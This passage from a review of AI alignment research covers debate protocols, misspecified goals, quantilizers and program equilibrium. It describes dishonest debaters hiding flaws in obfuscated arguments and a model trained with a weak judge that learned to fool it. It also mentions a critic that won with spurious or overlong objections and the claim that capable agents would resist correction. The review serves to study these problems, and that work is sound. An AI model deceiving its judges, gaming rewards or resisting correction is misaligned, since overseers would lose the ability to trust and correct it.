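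Barnes and her colleagues ran into the problem when people debated physics questions in front of human judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters had also succeeded by being evasive or by changing what their words meant, but new rules dealt with those tactics. For example, a debater could expose a change of meaning by questioning a copy of the opponent saved at the time of an earlier statement. No rule dealt with obfuscated arguments. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they studied, and a judge could not easily distinguish it from a long honest argument.

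This evidence consists of worked examples. The researchers did not measure how often the tactic wins or systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. They concluded that people can trust a debate only if checking random parts of the argument would reveal a flaw, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion fails only if the argument has many flaws.

### Writing out the whole argument

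One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Because every step is simple, Alice can no longer hide a flaw inside a claim too hard for Bob to evaluate. This is the basic form of the method introduced in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023).

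The method works for any problem whose solution people could verify by reading a polynomially long argument. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If human judgement is consistent, the honest debater always wins, so honesty is a dominant strategy (the best one whatever the opponent does). The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

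A second version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose Alice leaves a study out of a review of research on caffeine and learning because she thinks it is flawed. She must state the probability that a person would agree, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters and compares the results with her figure. Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires that if each one shifts by at most x, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kx, for some number K.

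The number of human judgements then grows with K², and the constant is large. Even if K is 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million samples of human judgement, because it measures the disputed probability to within 1/600. A sharper analysis might reduce that number. The protocol also guarantees the honest side only a 3/5 probability of winning, though repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that probability.

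A more basic problem is that Alice must write everything down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. A coding system, for instance, would have to explain every piece of its program in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

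Prover-estimator debate again splits claims into subclaims, but Bob no longer has to find the false one. It first appeared in 2025, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrected an error in the main theorem. Alice, the prover, splits her claim, and Bob, the estimator, estimates each subclaim's probability. Alice then picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She gains in proportion to his error if she got its direction right and loses in proportion to it if she got it wrong.

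Suppose a false claim depends on 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 99%. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can therefore reject the claim without finding the flaw.

But Bob could do the same to a true claim. If all 100 subclaims are true, he can still say that one is probably false and give each a probability of 99%. Alice gains only 0.01 by correcting him. The protocol therefore favours honest provers only when their arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, regardless of how the errors are related. An argument that needs all 100 subclaims to be true has a ρ of 100,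 while one that needs only some of them can have a much lower ρ.

An honest Alice is guaranteed a minimum expected payoff if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. A suitable Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's expected payoff below that minimum, even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

The result holds on average over a set of questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right answer to any particular one. It also uses the Stackelberg equilibrium, a weaker notion of equilibrium than the one in the 2023 protocol. One player, here Alice, commits to a strategy first, and the other chooses the best response. The Bob who can counter Alice depends on the strategy she has chosen.

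The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but it builds his strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. Developers would instead have to hope that training finds him. The bound on his size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so the method needs arguments that split into only a few subclaims at a time.

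### Checking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round.

Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is actually false, at most 49 papers support it, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random then has at least a 17/66 chance of catching her, or about one in four. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding that error.

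| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Minimum chance that one check finds an error | Sensitivity, ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 17 | 26% | about 4 | 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 1 | 2% | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 steps hold, and all are needed | 1 | 1% | 99 | 970,299 |

Whether a paper supports the claim may itself depend on 99 smaller questions, and each of those on 99 more. With three levels, there are 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom. But if ρ is at most 4 at every level, a lie at the top leads Bob to a false answer at the bottom with probability at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. Running 191 debates catches the lie with 95% probability, and a person has to answer only one question per debate.

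For rules other than majority voting, Li and colleagues define ρ as the argument's fractional block sensitivity. Suppose someone changes answers at random, always flipping the conclusion, and spreads the changes so that the most frequently changed answer is changed as rarely as possible. If that answer is changed with probability 1/ρ, the sensitivity is ρ. This equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable. The calculation also gives the probability with which Bob should pick each subclaim.

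An honest Alice always wins if she has a sufficiently stable argument and can answer its subclaims. An honest Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each debate of d levels, whatever Alice does. The guarantee applies to every question, not just on average, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both. Bob checks subclaims at random, so he doesn't need to know which are false. An unlimited debater wouldn't need random checks because it could name the false subclaim, but they are a good strategy for a bounded debater, much as one would expect from bounded optimality.

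The proof assumes that the human answers at the bottom are always correct. If people instead misjudged 1% of those questions at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 191 debates 85% of the time, so the judge would have to count her losses instead of rejecting her after one. She would lose about two on average, and a liar who was as hard to catch as possible would lose about five, so telling the two apart reliably would take more debates. If people made the same mistake every time, more debates wouldn't help.

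### Where the redesign stops

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask about particular claims. This holds even if Bob is honest, works with the judge as a team, and both can see Alice's entire argument. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is always some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if they were different, but that the team is unlikely to examine. With m questions, the probability that the team examines any of them is at most m/ρᵈ. If it examines none, it can't detect the difference.

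The team therefore needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions to have at least a 95% chance of being right, both when the claim is true and when it is false. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, the minimum is 58 questions, while the protocol uses 191. If all 99 steps are needed at each level, the minimum is about 873,000.

This total includes questions that Bob answers himself by predicting what a person would say, so it limits the combined work of Bob and the judge, not just human time. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same argument with one human answer, but Bob would have to examine all 970,299 bottom-level questions to find the right one to ask. The bound also applies only to a particular argument, and Alice can use a more stable argument for the same claim if she can find one.

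Long proofs are a hard case because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write mathematical subclaims as proofs that a computer can check, and debate only the less exact subclaims. Classical results about interactive proofs avoid this kind of limit by using the code of the computation being checked, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement.

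*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an approach without the second debater. A single system can prove its answer to the judge if either the computation still gives the right result when a small fraction of the human answers are corrupted, or those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is a special case of low sensitivity, so arguments must still be robust without an opponent.

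### Experiments with real models

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 mostly tested whether hearing an opponent or critic helps a weaker judge, and the results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The human judges had no expertise in these subjects, and about half started with the wrong general view. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI adviser, which might be defending either statement, did not improve it. Groups of judges with weighted votes did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

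These gains are real, but random guessing between two options is right half the time, so an honest debater was still far from winning reliably. Language models gained less consistently as judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some support for the idea that lying is harder. It finds that models persuade better when they argue for what they believe, but that defending the opposite view can lead them to make more elaborate and higher-quality arguments.

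In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics on programming and logic puzzles. A critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it. These differences may explain when a critic helps, but five pairings are too few to confirm this. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

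Training may matter more than a single debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

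The improvement depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, a word limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent study by Wells and others, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

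None of these experiments tests the guarantees directly. The debaters exchanged a few statements about a whole answer. They did not split it into subclaims over several levels, and they did not lose for making an argument that was too sensitive. Elasky and colleagues distinguish their protocol from the theoretical ones. Kenton and colleagues trained both roles simultaneously in a single model, whereas under the prover-estimator theory the estimator should be updated several times for each update to the prover. The experiments do bear on an assumption behind all the theorems, that the judge can reliably settle the final question. The judges had to read much more than one simple claim, and they were often wrong.

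## Almost-right goals

Without a critic, Kenton and colleagues' model learned to raise its scores in ways that made it less accurate, because the scores only roughly matched what the researchers wanted. Any goal that designers write down can similarly differ from the one they have in mind. The ideal agent here has exactly the right goal, and the partial approximation has most of it. A mostly right goal can lead to unlimited losses, although an agent that optimizes less, has fewer options or receives regular corrections may still be worth using.

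### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources rule out having a lot of everything. The robot keeps raising its score until it is as close to the maximum as it can get.

Suppose the true value of the world is

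V = ln x + ln y,

where x + y can be at most 10, and the robot cares only about x. The world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, with four units of resources unused.

| x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.20 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

At first the robot can increase x by using spare resources, without reducing y. Once x reaches 7, it has to take from y. Stopping anywhere between x = 3 and x = 9 is better than doing nothing, which is worth 2.20. Optimizing fully is worse than either, because value falls without limit as y approaches zero. The right place to stop depends on the starting state. The best possible state is (5, 5), worth 3.22, so a robot that starts there does harm from its first step.

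Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which this must happen. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a compact set. The second is that an attribute missing from the goal can fall low enough for this to happen. If y could never drop below 2, the robot would finish at (8, 2), which is still better than doing nothing. When both conditions hold, optimizing any incomplete goal, even one that includes nine attributes out of ten, eventually brings value below any given level, whatever optimization method the robot uses.

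Separability doesn't prevent it either. In the example, x and y contribute independently to value, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell even use separability in a simple test for when the first condition holds. If there were a third attribute z, a robot whose goal left out only z would keep x and y in their ideal ratio, as Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem predicts. But it would still drive z towards zero, because all three attributes draw on the same resources.

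### Two remedies

One remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. In the example, it would stop at (7, 3), since it could raise x further only by lowering y. Any gain in its score would then be a real gain. This is difficult because designers must stop the robot from affecting a large set of things they haven't listed.

The other remedy is for the person to replace the robot's goal at regular intervals. This fails if the robot might destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x before anyone could react, in which case the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for its goal. The person can then tell it to raise whichever attributes currently yield the most value per unit of resources. At (7, 3), a little more x is worth 1/7 per unit and a little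 more y is worth 1/3, so the person should tell the robot to raise y. If the robot moves slowly enough between updates, every step is an improvement.

Combining the two remedies is sure to reach the best state, though neither is sure to do so alone. At each step, the robot may trade only the attribute that yields the most value per extra unit of resources against the one that yields the least, with everything else held constant. Suppose V = ln x + ln y + ln z, there are 15 units of resources, and the world starts at (9, 5, 1). Trading x against z leads to (5, 5, 5) and raises value from 3.81 to 4.83.

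These remedies are different designs rather than better approximations, because the goal stays incomplete throughout. But they are demanding for the person, who must know what matters most at each moment and how to weigh it. The second remedy also needs a corrigible agent, since the robot must accept each new goal.

### Worse than an unrelated goal

In the two-attribute example, a half-right goal is still better than an unrelated one. A robot whose only goal was paperclips would take the resources that both x and y depend on, and the value at (0.001, 0.001) is −13.8.

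Brian Tomasik argues on his website Reducing Suffering that this order can reverse. An AI that makes paperclips has no particular interest in minds. One that has learned most of what people value would create many beings of the kind people care about, and a small error could make their lives terrible, which Tomasik calls a near miss. In his simplest case, an AI has a perfect representation of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so it minimizes them. A more accurate representation then makes the result worse. As with power and accuracy in the toy agent, improving one feature does harm while the other is wrong. In a milder case, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it has a slightly mistaken idea of happiness and creates minds with severe mental illness.

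He also gives an example from the 2016 US presidential campaign. An aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked whether an email asking the chairman to change his password was real. A colleague replied that it was "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training a language model to write positive text when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced nonsense, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural English while being trained toward the lowest ratings. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during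 the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

Tomasik offers a rough calculation for people who care mainly about preventing suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI with the goal of preventing suffering can remove only that millionth, but the same AI with its goal reversed would create the maximum. Giving an AI this goal therefore increases expected suffering if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million.

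The answer changes for someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight. If the best and worst futures are worth 1 and −1, and the default is close to 0, an AI with probability q of having the sign of its goal reversed is worth 1 − 2q on average. This is better than the default if q is below about one half.

### How likely are near misses?

Tomasik calls the reversed sign a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory can correct random bit flips, and separate teams could specify the goal independently and compare results. OpenAI's bug would have been obvious to anyone who read the model's output as it trained, and the researchers suggested letting any rater stop a training run. These checks are less likely to catch a subtle mistake about what makes a mind happy.

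A near miss might also be less bad than an unrelated goal. An AI with roughly human values might avoid creating the worst kinds of agony, while an AI that only wants to make paperclips would have no objection to simulating minds in agony if the computation were useful. Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion about which is worse overall. He expects the risk of near misses to be close to zero if nobody works on alignment, zero if the work succeeds perfectly, and highest somewhere in between.

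*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives some reason to think that the peak is a long way off. It agrees that maximizing the opposite of the true goal would typically be far worse than maximizing an unrelated one. But the opposite goal contains exactly as much information about people's preferences as the true goal, so designers could fully make this mistake only after nearly solving the problem of specifying human values. They could make it on a narrow task much sooner, as OpenAI did.

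How much information would a safe goal need? Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that is very capable and whose goal stays fixed. They prove that, for its results to stay above a safety threshold, the number of bits must be at least

D/p.

Here p is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two yes-or-no gambles. The first succeeds with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with probability close to the value of optimizing an unrelated goal. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits.

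That is less than 300 kilobytes, a manageable amount. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger totals by supposing that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that designers would need to describe millions or billions of them because most would turn out to be unattainable. Their theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, an assumption they relax only for groups of outcomes that all have the same value. The bound explains well why fixed goals are hard to specify, but whether the task is hopeless depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

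These arguments don't establish the probability of a near miss, but they support giving some attention to the worst errors, separately from the general effort to get goals right. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argues for such "fail-safe" measures because avoiding very bad outcomes might be much easier than getting everything right.

### When imperfect alignment is good enough

People often rely on others whose goals differ from their own, such as financial advisers who charge fees. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to hand decisions to an AI whose goals differ from the user's. They consider how well its values match the user's, how accurate its beliefs are, and what options it has (its reach).

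Their strictest standard is that the user is willing to let the AI make any decision. If the user and the AI share values, this requires what earlier work called total trust, which means that if the user learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least t, the user must expect the same. If their values may differ, the AI must share every strict preference between two options that the user has after learning the AI's beliefs and values.

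An example adapted from the paper shows why a single disagreement is enough to break this. Alice thinks rain is 50% likely, and an AI's forecasts are too close to 50%. It always rains when the AI says 60% and never rains when it says 40%. Someone will offer Alice a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She can safely let the AI decide, because at every price it does at least as well as she would. But suppose the bet costs $0.90 and is void unless the forecast is 60%. Alice would accept, since she can't lose, and the AI would refuse. Herrmann and colleagues' proof works the same way. Wherever the two would disagree, one can construct a decision in which only that disagreement matters.

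Much less is needed when the user knows roughly which decisions will come up. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and both open a box if its average payoff is at least zero. Bob can reach two boxes that Alice can't:

| Equally likely payoffs | Opened? | Average result | Available to |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | Yes | 2 | Both |
| −8, −4, 12 | Yes | 0 | Both |
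| −10, 2, 3 | No | 0 | Both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5, 5, 5 | Yes | 5 | Bob |

If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 and Bob 1.90. Alice should therefore delegate even if Bob keeps up to 1.23 each time for himself. She could gain even from an agent that wanted to hurt her. If her own best option is worth 2 and Bob can choose only between 4 and 5, a hostile Bob still gets her 4. If he can also choose −100, she should keep the decision.

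Limiting an agent's reach thus has the same effect as the floor under y in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A wrong goal is tolerable when the worst thing the agent can do is not very bad. This is hard to apply to a powerful AI because its user has to estimate which options it will find, and a single disastrous option can outweigh many good results. The model also treats both parties as ideal Bayesian maximizers. Herrmann and colleagues argue that universal trust would be even more demanding with real systems, whose goals are harder to read.

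### Guarding the critical cases

One response to incomplete goals is to keep adding to them. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates what this costs when N people and AI systems must come to agree on M objectives. Each pair's estimates of each objective must end up within ε of each other, with high probability. In the worst case, the number of bits they exchange must grow at least in proportion to

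M × N² × log(1/ε),

even if everyone is rational and has unlimited computing power. Going from 10 objectives and 5 participants to 100 objectives and 50 participants multiplies this by 1,000. For one natural class of methods, the cost also grows with the number of situations that each objective covers, and with how far apart the participants' beliefs were at the start.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a short list. The formula alone doesn't establish this, because work that grows in proportion to M is prohibitive only if M is enormous. The formula also measures agreement, and people can agree on something false. His more directly useful point is that, with many possible situations and limited data, training will miss some rare ones where errors are very harmful. He therefore advises directing oversight at the cases that matter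 most for safety.

Testers need far fewer tests if they know roughly where an agent will fail. Suppose an agent behaves disastrously in one situation out of a million. Testers who sample at random need about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of meeting that situation. If they know that it lies in a particular thousandth of all situations, such as those where the agent can delete backups, about 3,000 random tests there are enough.

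### Optimizing less

Designers can also make an agent pursue its goal less thoroughly instead of improving the goal. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. It measures that fraction by how often a trusted source, such as a careful person, would take each action. With q = 1%, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as the trusted person to take any given action. If that person would cause a disaster once in a million choices, the quantilizer would cause it at most once in 10,000. A maximizer would cause it every time if the disastrous action scored highest.

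A quantilizer's results depend heavily on its trusted source. In the example with x and y, suppose a careful person would leave x anywhere between 3 and 8 with equal probability, taking from y only when necessary. These choices have an average value of 2.73. A quantilizer that picks from the top fifth of them, with x between 7 and 8, averages 2.92. But if the person might leave x anywhere up to 10, the top fifth includes choices that use up almost all of y, and the quantilizer averages 1.57, which is worse than doing nothing. Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. If each choice has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent choices is 63%. Like a KL penalty, a quantilizer also protects much less if a model that imitates the person replaces the person.

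In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that a trained model never fully satisfies its training objective, because its capacity, data and training are limited, and that the objective never fully captures what the developers want. The result of strong optimization then depends on whether extreme scores come mostly from real quality or from error.

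Suppose the true quality of candidate models follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The measured score equals true quality, except that one model in 1,000 has a flaw that adds 10 points to its score. Choosing at random from the top 10% by score gives an average quality of 1.74, and choosing from the top 1% gives 2.43. Choosing from the top 0.1% gives an average of 0, because almost all of these models have the flaw. If the flaw also did harm, the average would be negative. The average score rises with each stricter cutoff, so someone looking only at scores would not notice the drop in quality.

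Maier and colleagues call the harmful version a "plausible default" for general-purpose systems because a complex goal leaves many ways for error to grow. They argue for this but don't prove it, and the theorems behind the argument cover particular families of distributions. They add that capable agents would tend to resist correction as their goals drifted from the intended ones. Because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they conclude that developers need to impose a limit, perhaps by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

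Both measures increase errors that Maier and colleagues blame for the gap between a model and its training objective. But when the objective is wrong, following it less closely can improve the result, much as Lipsey and Lancaster would expect. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits designers can convey about what they want, some goal optimized to some level beats the best policy chosen with no information, though the theorem doesn't identify that level.

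The proposal's main weakness is that developers can't know the right limit without knowing the breaking point. A rule that let the robot raise x by 4 would be ideal from (3, 3), but from (5, 5) it would take the world to (9, 1). Developers can do better when they have an independent measure of what they want. Kenton and colleagues could see where accuracy peaked because they had the correct answers to their mathematics problems. For goals that nobody can check this way, a limit is a precaution whose benefits and drawbacks are both uncertain. Marklund and colleagues point out that a limit also restricts how useful the system can be, and suggest updating the goal while the agent works, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy.

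## Guarantees that survive the limits: cooperation by proof and competing advisers

Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law holds for designers who can convey only a few bits about what they want, because the theorem accounts for that limit. A few other guarantees similarly hold despite limits. Programs with limited reasoning can cooperate where cooperation seems irrational, and a user who chooses imperfectly can get good advice from AI advisers with the wrong goals.

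### Programs that read each other's code

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical numbers, a player's payoffs are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two rational players who meet once therefore get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

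Now suppose that each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing. Game theorists have known since the 1980s that this makes cooperation possible. If one player submits a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, the other can do no better than submit the same program. But an extra space in one copy makes both defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no defector can exploit it.

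Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, but this is harder to see. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, which suggests an endless regress followed by defection. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports posing a version of this problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, none of whom at first reached the right answer by a valid argument.

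### Löb's theorem

They do so because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. For any statement P, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can also prove P. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones.

The proof uses a statement S that refers to itself: "if S is provable, then P is true".

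1. Suppose S is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Together with S, this gives a proof of P.
2. So if S is provable, P is provable, and by the theorem's assumption P is then true.
3. This is exactly what S states, so the system has now proved S.
4. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

For two FairBots, let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P has a proof, each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and P is true. The proof system can establish this implication from the two programs' code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. They can do this even if they are written in different programming languages.

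The argument doesn't depend on cooperation being good for anyone. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out in an interview that it works equally well with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped (Filan, 2026, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). Two programs that each defect if they can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperate, end up defecting.

### Limiting the length of proofs

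This FairBot is an ideal agent, since no algorithm can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Löb's theorem doesn't directly apply to FairBotₖ, because a proof might exist but be longer than k characters.

Critch therefore reworked the proof of the theorem, keeping track of how many characters each step needs. In the new version, p(k) is a statement about programs with limit k. Suppose the system can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold, provided that f(k) eventually outgrows

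E(c log k), for every constant c.

The logarithm appears because a proof about FairBotₖ must include the number k, which takes about log k digits to write. E(n) is the number of characters needed to prove within the system that an n-character proof exists. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems. In that case, FairBotₖ's limit, f(k) = k, grows much faster than the requirement. If E(n) were 2ⁿ, the requirement would grow like a power of k, and this proof of cooperation would fail.

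For example, suppose the shortest proof that two FairBots cooperate takes 100,000 characters plus one for each binary digit of the length limit k. Programs with a limit of 100,017 characters or more would find it, and programs with a lower limit would defect. Raising the limit from 100,017 to a million would lengthen the proof by only three characters. The figure of 100,000 is invented, because Critch proves that a threshold exists but doesn't calculate it.

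A program with too low a limit may miss a chance to cooperate, but it never cooperates with a defector, because it cooperates only after finding a proof. The ideal FairBot's protection against defectors therefore holds at every k, and its guarantee of mutual cooperation holds above the threshold.

Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs, whose proof-length limits may differ. Each must cooperate whenever it can find a short enough proof that the other will, and each must search further when its opponent's code is longer. Slightly more than 6L² extra characters of proof is enough for an opponent with L characters of code, or about six million for a 1,000-character opponent.

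A limit on proof length does not make the search practical. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more than 10³⁰ texts of 100 characters, so a real program would need a much better method than trying them all. If the opponent is a large neural network, it may also be impossible to prove anything about its output, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

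FairBot also needlessly cooperates with programs that would cooperate no matter what. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. But Oesterheld (2022) says in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the details of the proof search matter more for PrudentBot and raise some open problems.

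### Simulating the opponent instead

A program could also run its opponent's code and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this with a program that has a small probability ε of cooperating without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

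When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates unconditionally. Every program above it then copies that move, so both players cooperate. The average number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 if ε is 0.05.

An opponent that always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. Cooperating gives it 3, so defecting is better only if ε is above 2/3. Unlike FairBot, this program can lose a little against a defector, averaging 0.95 instead of 1 when ε is 0.05. A smaller ε reduces that loss but requires more simulations.

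Errors in copying change the best choice of ε. If a program copies the wrong move 1% of the time, two programs with ε = 0.05 will each cooperate only 86% of the time, because mistakes build up through the nested simulations. With ε = 0.3, they cooperate 98% of the time, though each would then lose 0.3 against a constant defector.

This design needs no logic and works on programs that nobody can interpret. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves that it also cooperates with FairBot. FairBot can prove that the simulating program will cooperate if FairBot does, which is enough for Löb's theorem to apply.

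With three or more players, the simple version can keep starting simulations without end, because a program that simulates two opponents starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average, or 1.9 if ε is 0.05. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw its depth of simulation in advance, then give smaller depths to the programs it simulates. If all programs can read the same random numbers, they can sustain any achievable outcome that is better for every player than the worst the others could impose on them. Without shared random numbers, they cannot sustain some of these outcomes.

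### When less memory helps

Players who can't read each other's code may still cooperate if they meet repeatedly. But if they know the game lasts 100 rounds, players without computational limits have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in round 99 either, and so on back to the start. Each gets 100 points in total, instead of the 300 they would get if both always cooperated.

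Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that this reasoning can fail if the players' strategies have limited complexity, even if the limits are very large and both players maximize their payoffs. The players are finite automata, which Neyman describes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* as machines with a fixed number of states. The current state determines the machine's action, and that state and the other player's action together determine the next state. The number of states measures how much the machine can remember.

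Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs only two states. With the payoffs above, the only plan that does better against it than constant cooperation is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 301 points instead of 300. A machine needs 100 states to do this, because it receives the same input every round and can identify the last round only by counting. If both players use tit for tat and have between 2 and 99 states available, they cooperate in every round and neither can gain by switching to another strategy.

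Giving both players a hundredth state makes the plan possible, so tit for tat is no longer an equilibrium. But players with enough memory to count can still come close to full cooperation in long games. According to Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, they can do so whenever at least one player's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds.

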